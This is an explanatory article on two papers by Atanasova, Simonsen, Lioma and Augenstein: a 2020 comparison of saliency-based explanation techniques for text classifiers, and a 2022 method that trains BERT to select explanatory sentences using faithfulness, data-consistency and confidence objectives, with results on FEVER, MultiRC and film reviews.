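# Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation by Atanasova, Simonsen, Lioma and Augenstein

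## Explaining a text classifier, and the 2020 study of how to judge explanations

Diagnostics-guided explanation generation is a method for training a text classifier to pick out the sentences that explain its own decisions. A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. The classifiers here are neural networks, and reading their millions of numerical parameters does not reveal why they chose a particular label. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), which appeared at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in 2022, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained such a network to meet three measurable standards for its explanations. The standards come from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), in which Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues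 compared existing explanation techniques. That study appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

Pepa Atanasova, Jakob Grue Simonsen, Christina Lioma and Isabelle Augenstein, all at the University of Copenhagen, wrote both papers, with Atanasova as first author. The papers are chapters 7 and 8 of her 2022 doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*. Her three co-authors supervised the thesis, with Augenstein as principal supervisor.

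### A label and the grounds for it

Suppose a fact-checking classifier receives the claim "The Harlow Bridge opened before the Second World War", together with this passage (both are invented):

The Harlow Bridge crosses the Tam near Eastwick. Engineers laid its foundations in 1936. The war stopped the work, and the first cars crossed in 1951. About 9,000 vehicles now use it every day.

The classifier labels its input "supports" or "refutes". Here it outputs "refutes" with a confidence of 0.97, where confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to its label. In the 2022 paper, an explanation is the set of input sentences that the model selects as the grounds for its label. A good explanation here would be sentence 3. In the 2020 study, an explanation gives each word a saliency score, which is how much the word contributed to the prediction according to a given explanation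 technique. For example, "1951" might get 0.9 and "vehicles" 0.02. A human rationale is what annotators marked as the grounds for the correct label. They would presumably mark sentence 3 too.

The classifier may not have compared the dates, even though the explanation matches the human rationale. Perhaps most claims in its training data that contained the word "before" were false, and the network learned to associate the word with "refutes". It would then output "refutes" whatever the passage contained, and sentence 3 would still look like an excellent explanation. As Atanasova recounts in the thesis, Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that fact-checking models often predict from the claim alone.

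Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce plausible text, but the text may not be faithful. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is wrong about how the model reached it.

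Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot show whether an explanation reflects how the model works, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed one. They say the same of testing whether explanations improve people's decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model works. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

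If this is right, anyone who wants faithful explanations needs measurements that do not pass through human opinion. Atanasova and her co-authors set out to supply some. They use the term diagnostic property for a measurable quality of an explanation, and their 2020 study scores explanation techniques on five of them. (One of the five does rest on human annotation, and it matters a good deal later how far it can be trusted.)

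### The design of the comparison

By 2020 researchers had many explanation techniques to choose from, but these could give contradictory results for the same sentence. Earlier comparisons had mostly been limited to one model, one dataset or one type of technique, but Atanasova and colleagues varied all three.

Their three tasks all came with words that human annotators had marked as important. None of them is a fact-checking task.

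- In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If an adult in black "holds a stick" in the first sentence and an adult walks away "empty-handed" in the second, the label is "contradiction" and those are the marked words. The pairs average 27 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which annotators marked about five.
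- The film reviews call for a judgement of sentiment. They are long, at 835 tokens on average with 56 marked, and few: 1,399 for training and 199 for testing.
- The tweets also call for a judgement of sentiment. They average about 20 tokens, and annotators marked roughly half of them.

The 2020 study used three kinds of network on each task. A convolutional network (CNN) detects short patterns of neighbouring words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text in sequence and keeps a memory of what came before. BERT is a Transformer, a larger network already trained on a great deal of text, that represents each word in a way that depends on all the others. BERT was the most accurate on every task. On e-SNLI its macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was 89.2 out of 100, against 79.3 for the LSTM and 76.8 for the CNN. For every combination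 of task and network, the study included five models trained from different random seeds and five untrained copies with random weights.

They then applied six explanation techniques from three families. Gradient techniques calculate how sharply the output would change if the input changed slightly. Saliency uses this gradient directly, InputXGradient multiplies it by the input, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at certain points as the gradient is calculated backwards through the network. Perturbation techniques remove words and measure how the output changes. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time, while Shapley sampling estimates a word's average contribution across many combinations of present and absent words. LIME, the only simplification technique in the study, fits a simple linear model that approximates the network near a single input, and takes the word scores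 from that model.

A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and gradient techniques need an extra step to turn it into a single score. The 2020 study tested the two usual options, the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. For the list (3, −3), the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 4.2. This choice determined whether two of the three gradient techniques worked at all.

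### Five properties and their measures

**Human agreement** is the overlap between the saliency scores and the human rationale. The authors rank the words of an input by saliency, go down the list, and at each word that annotators marked, calculate the share of words so far that are marked. The average of these shares is the average precision. If annotators marked two words and the technique ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The score is the mean over all inputs, and higher is better. The authors compute saliency for the correct label even where the model chose another, so on the model's mistakes the score rates an explanation for a decision that the model did not make.

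**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the prediction in fact depended on. To measure it, the authors replace the most salient 10% of words with a mask token, then the most salient 20%, and so on up to 100%, and record the model's performance each time. If the technique has found the words that matter, performance should collapse early. The area under the curve turns this into one number. Take a model that scores 90 on intact text and 20 on fully masked text. If its performance falls in a straight line to 20 by the time a fifth of the words are gone and then stays there, the area is 27. If it declines evenly all the way, the area is 55. Lower is therefore better. (The printed formula subtracts each performance from the original one, which would make higher better, but the reported results only make sense the other way round.)

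**Confidence indication** is how well the model's confidence can be predicted from the explanation. Each word has a saliency score for every possible label. When the model is confident, the scores for the chosen label should be well above the scores for the others. The authors summarise these gaps, use them to predict the confidence by logistic regression, and report the mean absolute error, so lower is better. BERT is nearly always confident, so a regression can achieve a low error by predicting the average every time. The authors therefore also report errors after repeating the low-confidence training cases until every band of confidence was equally common.

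**Rationale consistency** measures whether two models that work in similar ways get similar explanations for the same input. The study compares the models' activations, the values inside each network as it processes the input, because models can reach the same prediction in different ways. It calculates the distance between the two models' activations and the distance between their explanations, then reports the Spearman rank correlation between these distances. A correlation near 1 means that explanations differ most where the models' inner workings differ most, and 0 means there is no relation. The untrained copies provide pairs of models that work differently from each other.

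**Dataset consistency** instead compares one model's explanations for two inputs. Similar inputs should receive similar explanations. The authors again measure the similarity of inputs from the model's activations and report a rank correlation. Comparing every pair in a test set would take too long, so they used 4,000 pairs per dataset, half of which were the pairs with the most words in common.

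The 2022 paper later took faithfulness, confidence indication and dataset consistency (under the name data consistency) as training objectives.

### Results

BERT on e-SNLI gives the clearest picture. The first row of the table holds the scores of a "technique" that assigns saliency at random.

| Technique | Human agreement (higher is better) | Faithfulness area (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) | Rationale consistency (higher is better) | Dataset consistency (higher is better) |
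|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .297 | 56.05 | .087 | −.004 | .047 |
| Saliency, L2 | .615 | 38.01 | .078 | .297 | .027 |
| Saliency, mean | .614 | 37.98 | .078 | .356 | .378 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | .624 | 37.05 | .078 | .311 | .399 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .356 | 56.98 | .079 | −.102 | .319 |
| Guided Backpropagation, L2 | .615 | 38.01 | .078 | .297 | .404 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | .340 | 53.43 | .080 | .064 | .400 |
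| Occlusion | .537 | 55.24 | .074 | .215 | .215 |
| Shapley sampling | .511 | 56.05 | .071 | .310 | .285 |
| LIME | .465 | 48.14 | .068 | .519 | .372 |

Shapley sampling has the same faithfulness area and standard deviation as random scores, which may be a copying error. Saliency with the L2 norm matches Guided Backpropagation in every column except the last, where its .027 looks out of place.

InputXGradient with the L2 norm comes first on both human agreement and faithfulness, and beats random scores by a wide margin. When Atanasova and colleagues rescaled all five measures and averaged them, a gradient technique came first or second in each of the nine combinations of task and network. LIME came first in two of the nine, including BERT on e-SNLI. The gradient techniques also need little computation. The study found that Shapley sampling took about 330 times as much computation as InputXGradient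 on these short sentence pairs, and several thousand times as much on the film reviews.

Averaging the gradient instead of taking its L2 norm gave InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation some of the worst scores in the study. The authors suggest that a mean over so many values smooths out the differences between words. This can't fully explain the low scores, because plain Saliency did about equally well with either method (.614 against .615). A more likely cause is that positive and negative values cancel, as in the (3, −3) example. Common implementations of Saliency take absolute values before averaging, which prevents this.

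The order changes for confidence indication, where LIME, Shapley sampling and Occlusion beat the gradient techniques. The differences in the table are small, but when the confidence bands are evened out, LIME's error is .136 and Shapley sampling's is .158, compared with .258 for InputXGradient with the L2 norm and .276 for random scores. The authors expected this because these techniques score words by how much the model's output, and so its confidence, changes when words are added or removed. The CNN is a partial exception, because the averaged InputXGradient, which did poorly elsewhere, had the lowest error on both film reviews and tweets.

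The finding most relevant to the 2022 paper is that faithfulness and human agreement did not reliably rise together, so one cannot substitute for the other. Occlusion on e-SNLI is the clearest example. Its agreement with human annotators is .537, far above the .297 of random scores, yet masking the words it ranks highest hurts BERT barely more than masking words at random (55.24 against 56.05). With InputXGradient and the L2 norm, the CNN has lower human agreement than BERT (.580 against .624) but a better faithfulness area (31.55 against 37.05). The two measures are still related, since the four techniques with the highest human agreement in the table are also the four most faithful.

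The results from untrained networks are a stronger argument against judging explanations by human agreement than the one the authors make. An LSTM with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no reasons for an explanation to get right. Yet saliency scores from such a network reached .411 agreement with annotators on e-SNLI, well above random scores and not so far below the trained LSTM's .502. On film reviews, the trained LSTM scored .108 and the untrained one .106. BERT's agreement did rise with training, as one would hope, from .255 to .614. But human agreement evidently depends partly on things unrelated to what a model has learned.

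*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side, from a different kind of explanation. It reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness for explanations that large language models write in their own words. GPT-4o, a language model, judged the plausibility, and the measure of faithfulness was also different. The authors urge caution because the sample was small. Even if the correlation were solid, a given explanation could still be plausible and unfaithful, which is the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

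The comparison can show that one technique scores better than another on a given faithfulness measure, for a given network and task. It can't show that the measure captures the model's reasons, which has to be assumed. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that masking tests treat the parts of an input as contributing independently of one another, an assumption they decline to endorse. For example, if the passage about the bridge had contained a second sentence giving the opening date, masking sentence 3 alone would have left the label unchanged, and a correct explanation would have scored worse as a result. Later work raised further doubts about such measures.

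The consistency measures also have problems. For the CNN on film reviews, random saliency scores reached a rationale consistency of .426, when it should be near zero because random scores carry no information about the model. Something other than explanation quality must have produced the correlation.

The faithfulness results for film reviews are also hard to interpret. With BERT, random scores had an area of 49.26. The best technique, Saliency with the L2 norm, had 49.05, with a standard deviation of about 9 across the five models, and Occlusion was far worse than random at 69.00. Perhaps none of the techniques can find the words that BERT relies on in a long text, or perhaps the test doesn't work on long reviews because they repeat their verdict so often that no small set of words is decisive. The scores would look much the same in either case. The average review is also longer than the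 512 tokens that BERT can take in at once, and the test set had only 199 reviews.

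## How the 2022 model turns three properties into training objectives

The techniques in the 2020 study explain a network that has already finished training, so the only remedy for a poor score is to use another technique. In the 2022 paper, Atanasova and colleagues built a network that outputs a label and an explanation together, so training can improve the explanation. Training may make the explanation a more accurate account of how the network works, or it may change the network so that it works more as the explanation implies.

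"Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation" trains its model on three datasets. FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia articles. MultiRC contains questions about short passages, each with a proposed answer that the model labels true or false. The third dataset contains film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative.

### The base model

Atanasova and colleagues illustrate the method with a MultiRC question, "What is Bernardo's last name?", the proposed answer "Smith" and seven sentences from the passage. Suppose the passage contained only these seven. The model gives "Call me Bernardo" a score of 0.9, "Of course, Señor Flynn" 0.7 and "And stop calling me señor" 0.5. The other four sentences score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model selects every sentence that scores at least 0.5, so its explanation consists of the three quoted sentences. It labels the answer "false" with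 a confidence of 0.9.

It gets there in four steps.

1. BERT processes the question, the proposed answer and all the sentences as one text, with a marker token before the question and before each sentence. BERT's last layer represents each marker as a list of numbers that depends on the whole text.
2. An added layer turns each sentence's marker into one score per label, for how much the sentence matters to that label. The model keeps the scores for the label it predicts, and a sigmoid function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1.
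3. A second added layer turns the question's marker into a probability for each label.
4. The model multiplies the label probabilities by the sentence scores to get its final prediction, so the label depends on the explanation. (The authors do not spell out how one probability per label combines with a score for every sentence.)

The base model learns by minimising the sum of two losses:

loss = label cross-entropy + explanation cross-entropy

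Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If "false" is correct, a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, while a confidence of 0.1 gives 2.30. The explanation loss applies the same penalty to every sentence, with the human rationale as the right answer. If the model scores "Of course, Señor Flynn" at 0.7, the loss is 0.36 if annotators marked the sentence and 1.20 if they did not. The supervised model is trained on these two losses alone and serves as the baseline for measuring the effect of the added objectives in the main experiments.

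The authors derive this design from the joint probability of the label y and the explanation e given the input x, which they split in two:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | e)

The split is valid only if the label depends on the input solely through the sentences selected as the explanation, and the network doesn't enforce this. The question's marker already contains information from the whole text when the second layer uses it, so unselected sentences can still influence the label. Multiplying by the sentence scores makes the label depend on the explanation but doesn't remove its other dependencies. A network that outputs "refutes" whenever a claim contains the word "before", as in the bridge example, could still learn to select the sentence that annotators marked.

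### Designs that guarantee more

Other designs do enforce the assumption. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of datasets with human rationales, and all three datasets in the 2022 paper come from it. One of its baselines is a pipeline of two separately trained models. The first picks out part of the text, and the second predicts the label from that part alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful, because anyone can see what text the second model used. Atanasova and colleagues object that the first model has to choose its text without knowing which label the choice should explain. The pipeline they use for comparison also extracts just one sentence, which is not enough for the Bernardo example. "Of course, Señor Flynn" contains the surname, but only the reply reveals that Flynn and Bernardo are the same man.

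Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, get a similar guarantee from a single network. They pair the question with each sentence separately and run BERT on each pair. They also run it on the question alone, because a model can sometimes guess the label without evidence. The input with the highest confidence supplies both the label and the explanation. During training, each input's loss is weighted by its confidence relative to the others, which rewards high confidence on sentences that lead to the correct label. This requires no human rationales. Glockner and colleagues point out that the explanation is faithful only at the level of whole sentences, since part of the chosen sentence may have played no role.

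Their network has trouble when the evidence is spread out. Encoding every combination of sentences would take too much memory, so they combine the separate representations of at most two. Every MultiRC question needs at least two sentences, and about 28% of the training cases need three or more. The 2022 model can select any number of sentences, and its representation of each takes the others into account, which should help it to connect Flynn with Bernardo. But the representation of a selected sentence may then carry information from sentences that the model did not select. Faithfulness is therefore no longer guaranteed and has to come from training, which may not achieve it.

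### The faithfulness objective

To train for faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues treat each sentence's score as a probability and draw a selection at random. "Call me Bernardo" gets in nine times out of ten, and "And stop calling me señor" half the time. The network then predicts the label twice more, once with the unselected sentences masked and once with the selected ones masked. If the selection is sufficient, the selected sentences alone should produce the original label. If it is complete, the unselected sentences alone should not. The network tries to maximise a reward:

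reward = matches on selected − matches on unselected − |share selected − λ|

A match is a prediction that agrees with the original label, so for a single input the first two terms are each 1 or 0. The last term penalizes selecting more or less than a target share, λ, of the sentences. Without it, the model could easily collect the reward by selecting the entire passage.

Suppose the draw selects the three sentences in the example. They make up 43% of the passage, and λ is 0.5, so the penalty is 0.07. If the model still predicts "false" from those three sentences but not from the other four, the reward is 1 − 0 − 0.07, or 0.93. A draw produces exactly this selection only about 9.5% of the time, so most of the training signal comes from other selections.

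The example also shows a weakness in the completeness term. The displayed sentences outside the explanation contain no surname, so a model given only those would have no evidence that Bernardo's surname was Smith and could reasonably answer "false" again. The reward would then be −0.07, although the explanation was just as good. The same can happen in FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues removed the claims labelled "not enough info" from their version, so the model has to output "supports" or "refutes" even when the evidence is gone.

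Their measures of sufficiency and comprehensiveness (their name for completeness) are more sensitive because they record the change in the model's confidence. If removing the explanation lowered the confidence in "false" from 0.9 to 0.6, comprehensiveness would be 0.3. The 2022 reward would treat this as no change, since the predicted label would still be "false".

Ordinary training can't maximise this reward, because it relies on calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. Here a sentence is either in or out, and a tiny change in its score usually leaves the draw as it was. Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation instead uses REINFORCE, a trial-and-error algorithm that Williams published in 1992. It makes a draw more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, or less likely if the reward was negative. After a reward of 0.93, the scores of the three selected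 sentences go up and those of the other four go down. The upward push on a selected sentence's score, applied before the sigmoid, is the reward times one minus the score. That is 0.47 for "And stop calling me señor" and 0.09 for "Call me Bernardo", which the model was already nearly sure to select. All the sentences in a draw share one reward, so an irrelevant sentence's score rises when it is drawn alongside a decisive one, and the difference between the two emerges only over many draws.

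In 2016, Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a network without human rationales to select words. The 2022 paper applies the idea to whole sentences and also uses human rationales in its main experiments.

### Data consistency and confidence indication

For data consistency, the network masks K random words in the input, scores the sentences again, and pays a penalty for any change:

data consistency loss = |scores on the original − scores on the masked copy|

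Earlier studies had found that insignificant changes to an input could alter its explanation substantially, so "Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation" tries to make its model more stable. It penalises the absolute change in a sentence's score rather than the square of the change, because a mask sometimes hides an important word. If the mask covers "Flynn", the score of that sentence should fall. Suppose it falls by 0.6 while another sentence's score changes by 0.05. The absolute penalty for the first change is 12 times as large as for the second, but a squared penalty would be 144 times as large. With squaring, the network would learn mainly from the cases where it was right to change its explanation.

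The objective for confidence indication summarises the sentence scores by their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation. In the example these are 0.9, 0.1, 0.44 and 0.26. A linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of the four numbers, uses them to predict the confidence of the label, and the network pays for the error:

confidence indication loss = |confidence − predicted confidence|

Here the confidence is 0.9. A layer that copied the maximum would predict it exactly, and one that predicted 0.8 would incur a loss of 0.1. The paper again uses the absolute error, this time because some sentences may point strongly towards the opposite label and produce outliers. The network can reduce this loss by adjusting its sentence scores or its confidence in the label until the two agree. An objective meant to improve the explanation can therefore change the prediction being explained, which the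 paper acknowledges as a side effect.

The training loss is the base loss plus whichever of the three terms are in use, with the reward subtracted because a higher reward is better. The terms have no weights, so there are three fewer settings to tune, and each property's influence depends on the size of its loss.

Both of these losses have a trivial solution. A network that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 and every label the same confidence would have perfectly stable explanations, and the linear layer could predict its confidence without error. The base loss rules this out because annotators marked some sentences and not others. The authors describe the three properties as learned "in an unsupervised way", which is true of the added terms, since none of them uses human rationales. But the main experiments always include the explanation loss, which does use them.

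### What changed between the papers

All three properties kept their purpose from the 2020 study, but none kept its definition.

| Property | 2020 measure | 2022 objective |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Mask words from the most salient down, and track the model's performance | Mask the unselected or the selected sentences, and check whether the label stays the same |
| Data consistency | Compare different inputs: similar activations should go with similar saliency scores | Compare an input with a masked copy of itself: the sentence scores should stay the same |
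| Confidence indication | Predict confidence from the gaps between the chosen label's saliency scores and those of the other labels | Predict confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores |

The 2022 faithfulness reward compares each new prediction with the label the model originally predicted instead of the correct label. This change is arguably an improvement, because an explanation of a mistaken prediction should account for the mistake.

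Data consistency lost more of its original meaning than the other two properties when it became a training objective. The 2020 measure is a correlation, so it rewards explanations that match where the model's inner workings match and differ where they differ. The 2022 objective rewards only similarity, so a network that gave every input identical explanation scores would satisfy it fully, despite getting no credit under the 2020 measure. However, using the masked copy takes much less computation, since it needs no search for similar inputs and no comparison of activations.

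Atanasova and colleagues left out the other two properties from their 2020 paper. Human agreement needed no separate term because the explanation loss already trains the model to match human rationales. Rationale consistency compares explanations from different models, so it would have required training a second network, which they considered too computationally demanding. For future work, they suggest testing whether another model, trained only on the explanations, could predict the first model's labels.

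### Training settings and the choice of λ

Atanasova and her colleagues started from the standard smaller version of BERT and trained it for up to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), in batches of eight inputs. They kept the version that did best on held-out validation data. Training took about seven hours for FEVER, three for MultiRC and two for film reviews. The reviews are too long for BERT, so they encoded up to 1,200 tokens of each in overlapping windows of 500. A sentence in a long review is therefore represented only in the context of its window.

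For data consistency, Atanasova et al. masked 10 words in each FEVER and MultiRC input, where the documents average a little over 300 tokens. They masked only one word in each film review, which is a very mild test of stability because the reviews are several hundred words long. They list 2, 5 and 10 as the values they tried, so it is unclear where the 1 came from.

The choice of λ is harder to understand. Atanasova and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and settled on 0.5, which makes half the sentences the target. Their dataset table puts human rationales at 20% of the text in FEVER, 17.4% in MultiRC and 9.35% in film reviews. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with λ, which is a share of sentences. In film reviews, annotators marked phrases, and Atanasova and colleagues count any sentence that contains one. But Glockner and colleagues report an average of 8.7 marked passages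 per review, and DeYoung and colleagues report an average of 37 sentences, so the share of sentences is probably no more than about a quarter, which is below even the lowest λ tried, 0.3.

Suppose a FEVER article has 12 sentences, which is about average, and the model predicts the same label from one decisive sentence alone but a different label without it. Selecting only that sentence means selecting 8% of the article, which gives a penalty of 0.42 and a reward of 0.58. Adding five irrelevant sentences raises the share to 50%, which removes the penalty and gives a reward of 1. The faithfulness objective thus favours the longer explanation, while the explanation loss favours the single sentence that annotators marked.

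When the authors compare explanations with human rationales, they keep only the highest-scoring sentence for FEVER and film reviews, so the comparison does not detect padding in those datasets. For MultiRC, they count every sentence that scores at least 0.5.

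## What the experiments found on fact-checking, question answering and film reviews

Atanasova and colleagues trained five versions of their model on each of the three ERASER datasets, which differ greatly in size. One version is the supervised model, three add a single objective to it, and the fifth adds all three objectives. They trained every version from three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of the results.

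- FEVER has 97,957 claims for training and 6,111 for testing. The ERASER version keeps only claims that a single Wikipedia article settles. One sentence is enough to settle nearly 99% of the training claims.
- MultiRC has 24,029 pairs of a question and a proposed answer for training, based on only 400 passages, and 4,848 pairs for testing.
- The film reviews, a dataset called Movies, number 1,600 for training and 200 for testing, so each test review is worth half a percentage point.

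The results below use three scores. Label F1 is the macro F1 of the predicted labels, and explanation F1 measures the overlap between the selected sentences and the human rationale. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets both the label and the whole explanation right. Where annotators marked several alternative rationales, the model only has to find one.

### Small gains on FEVER

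Data consistency was the only objective that raised all three scores on FEVER when added alone. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Model | Label F1 | Explanation F1 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 89.3 ± 0.4 | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| + data consistency | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 94.4 ± 0.0 | 80.8 ± 0.5 |
| + faithfulness | 89.5 ± 0.4 | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 75.4 ± 0.3 |
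| + confidence indication | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 78.5 ± 0.9 |
| + all three | 89.6 ± 0.1 | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 0.1 |
| Glockner and colleagues, with human rationales | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.1 | 83.9 ± 0.4 |

The gain of 0.5 in explanation F1 is several times the spread between seeds, so it is probably real. The gain of 0.4 in label F1 is no larger than the spread. Joint accuracy rose by 0.7, or about 43 of 6,111 claims, which is borderline. The spread is only a rough estimate because it comes from three seeds.

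Faithfulness training lowered joint accuracy on FEVER by 4.7 points, or about 290 claims. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the dataset's alternative rationales make it unclear which single sentence is the complete explanation. The objective may also contribute, because its shared reward can push an irrelevant sentence above the decisive one. Training with all three objectives eliminated the drop.

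Glockner and colleagues still had the best label F1 and joint accuracy. Plain BERT, which gives no explanation, scored 90.2 on labels, also slightly better than any version of the 2022 model.

The supervised model beats theirs by two points on explanation F1 but loses by almost four on joint accuracy, which is odd. The two explanation scores probably measure different things. The 2022 evaluation on FEVER takes only the model's top sentence, with a precision of 94.0. That would ordinarily mean the sentence was right for 94% of claims. Since the label was right for 89.4%, both would then be right for at least 83%, and joint accuracy could hardly be as low as 80.1.

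The likely answer is in the appendix, where Atanasova and colleagues say they macro-average the explanation scores too. If the two classes are "explanation" and "not explanation", the score also counts every irrelevant sentence the model correctly leaves out. A score of 94 would then mean the model chose correctly for about 89% of claims, which fits the joint accuracy. The explanation F1 can still be used to compare versions of the 2022 model, but it can't safely be compared with other researchers' scores.

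### Larger gains on MultiRC and film reviews

On MultiRC, data consistency raised joint accuracy from 16.2 to 19.3, with a spread of 0.4 for both models. This gain, about 150 more correct test cases, is the clearest in the paper. Explanation F1 rose from 78.3 to 79.4, mostly because the model selected fewer irrelevant sentences. In one example, the question is which colours Lucy definitely used in her picture, and the proposed answer is "Yellow and purple". The supervised model selected a sentence about a purple dress, one about yellow feathers, and one saying that she draws her family. With data consistency, it dropped the sentence about the family.

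Even so, the best version gets both the label and the whole explanation right in fewer than one case in five, although its label F1 is 71.7. This may be partly because many MultiRC questions can be answered without all the marked sentences. Glockner and colleagues trained three models that each use a single sentence, and all three gave the right label for 2,314 of the 4,848 test cases. Plain BERT reached a label F1 of 93.3 on those cases, but only 11.8 on the 641 that all three models got wrong. A correct label on MultiRC is therefore weak evidence that a model combined several sentences.

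On film reviews, data consistency raised label F1 from 87.4 to 90.0, which amounts to about five of the 200 test reviews. The gain exceeds the spread between seeds, 0.4 to 0.7, but that spread doesn't capture the chance involved in which reviews ended up in the test set. With 200 reviews, this chance gives an accuracy near 90% a standard error of about two points. Confidence indication, a very different objective, also reached 89.9. Both results only bring the model back to the level of plain BERT, at 90.1, so the added objectives may just have recovered performance lost by training the model to explain itself.

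The paper's text and its results table disagree in several places. Atanasova and colleagues say data consistency raises explanation F1 by up to 2.5 points, but the gains in the table are 0.5 on FEVER, 1.1 on MultiRC and 0.2 on film reviews. The 2.5 figure is close to the gain in label F1 on film reviews, so they may have confused the two columns. They kept the sentence in the version published at AAAI. They also call data consistency the most helpful objective for explanations on all three datasets, although faithfulness helped more on film reviews (1.1 points, about the size of the spread). They understate their model's lead over Glockner's in joint accuracy on MultiRC and film reviews, giving it as up to 9 points when it is 15.5 on film reviews.

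The abstract's claim that the method "markedly improves" explanation quality is therefore too strong if quality means agreement with human rationales. The best evidence for the claim is the joint accuracy on MultiRC.

### Whether the trained properties improved

Atanasova and colleagues also measured each property on the test data, because the added objectives targeted these properties rather than agreement with annotators. They call this a control experiment, since a model should improve at what it is trained to do.

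"Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation" measures faithfulness by how often the model keeps its label when it receives only the sentences it selected as its explanation (sufficiency) or only the unselected ones (completeness, where lower is better). On FEVER, the supervised model scored 85.1% on both, so by this test the selected sentences mattered no more to its label than the unselected ones.

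Faithfulness training raised sufficiency to 97.4% but lowered completeness only to 83.6%, meaning that the label stayed the same for about five in six claims when the explanation was removed. The gain in sufficiency may partly come from longer explanations, which the objective favours, because a model keeps its label more often when it is given more text. The paper does not report how many sentences the model selected in this test.

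The changes on the other two datasets were smaller. On MultiRC, sufficiency rose from 81.7% to 82.3% and completeness fell from 69.2% to 67.0%. On film reviews, sufficiency rose from 94.8% to 96.6% and completeness fell from 92.2% to 91.3%, changes that amount to two to four reviews. The paper doesn't report how much any of these figures vary across random seeds.

A model can predict the same label after its explanation is removed, even if that explanation was adequate. Atanasova and colleagues point out that FEVER articles and film reviews often contain more than one adequate explanation, and DeYoung and colleagues count about 1.5 pieces of evidence per FEVER claim. On MultiRC, mainly "false" labels stay the same, as in the Bernardo example. When Glockner and colleagues deleted the human rationales from the passages, plain BERT still recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of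 the true ones.

Atanasova and colleagues also raise a more worrying possibility, that the model has learned to predict the label without the evidence. Their example of a successful explanation illustrates this problem. The claim is that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*, and the correct label is "refutes". The supervised model gave that label with a confidence of 0.99, both with and without faithfulness training. Without it, the model selected a sentence with her date of birth and profession; with it, the model selected the sentence that gives her role in the film.

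The second explanation is clearly better for a reader, but it may not be more faithful, because the claim contains the words "did not". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims come with the label "refutes", which puts the phrase at the top of their list of give-away phrases for that label. As with the word "before" in the bridge example, the model may have refuted the claim because of those two words, in which case neither sentence explains its decision.

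Data consistency also improved on its own measure, the average change in sentence scores when the authors masked a few random words. This change fell from 3.68 to 2.56 on FEVER, from 7.83 to 3.01 on MultiRC and from 2.34 to 1.72 on film reviews. Sentence scores run from 0 to 1, so these figures must be on another scale, which the authors do not explain. The authors suggest that explanations vary less on film reviews because the texts are longer. A simpler reason is that they masked far fewer words in the reviews.

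For confidence indication, Atanasova and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its label with the score of its top sentence. The average gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 on FEVER, from 0.05 to 0.04 on MultiRC and from 0.12 to 0.05 on film reviews, so a reader could estimate the model's confidence fairly well from the explanation. But if the model is nearly always confident, a reader could estimate its confidence without any explanation, and the researchers did not repeat the correction for this that they used in 2020. Confidence is also not a good guide to whether the label is right. In their film review example, the supervised model wrongly chose "negative" with a confidence of 0.99, and the model with confidence indication correctly chose "positive", also with 0.99.

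All of these tests cover models with one added objective. The model with all three objectives had the highest joint accuracy on FEVER, but the paper does not report its sufficiency, completeness, consistency or confidence gap. It may have regained the accuracy lost in faithfulness training by becoming less faithful.

### What the models can do without the evidence

To find out how much the labels depend on the evidence, Atanasova and colleagues tested the trained models on the claim alone, or on the question and proposed answer alone. On FEVER, the supervised model reached a label F1 of 75.6 without the article, compared with 89.3 with it. Always choosing the same label would be right about half the time. This claim-only bias largely explains why the labels stayed the same when the explanation was removed.

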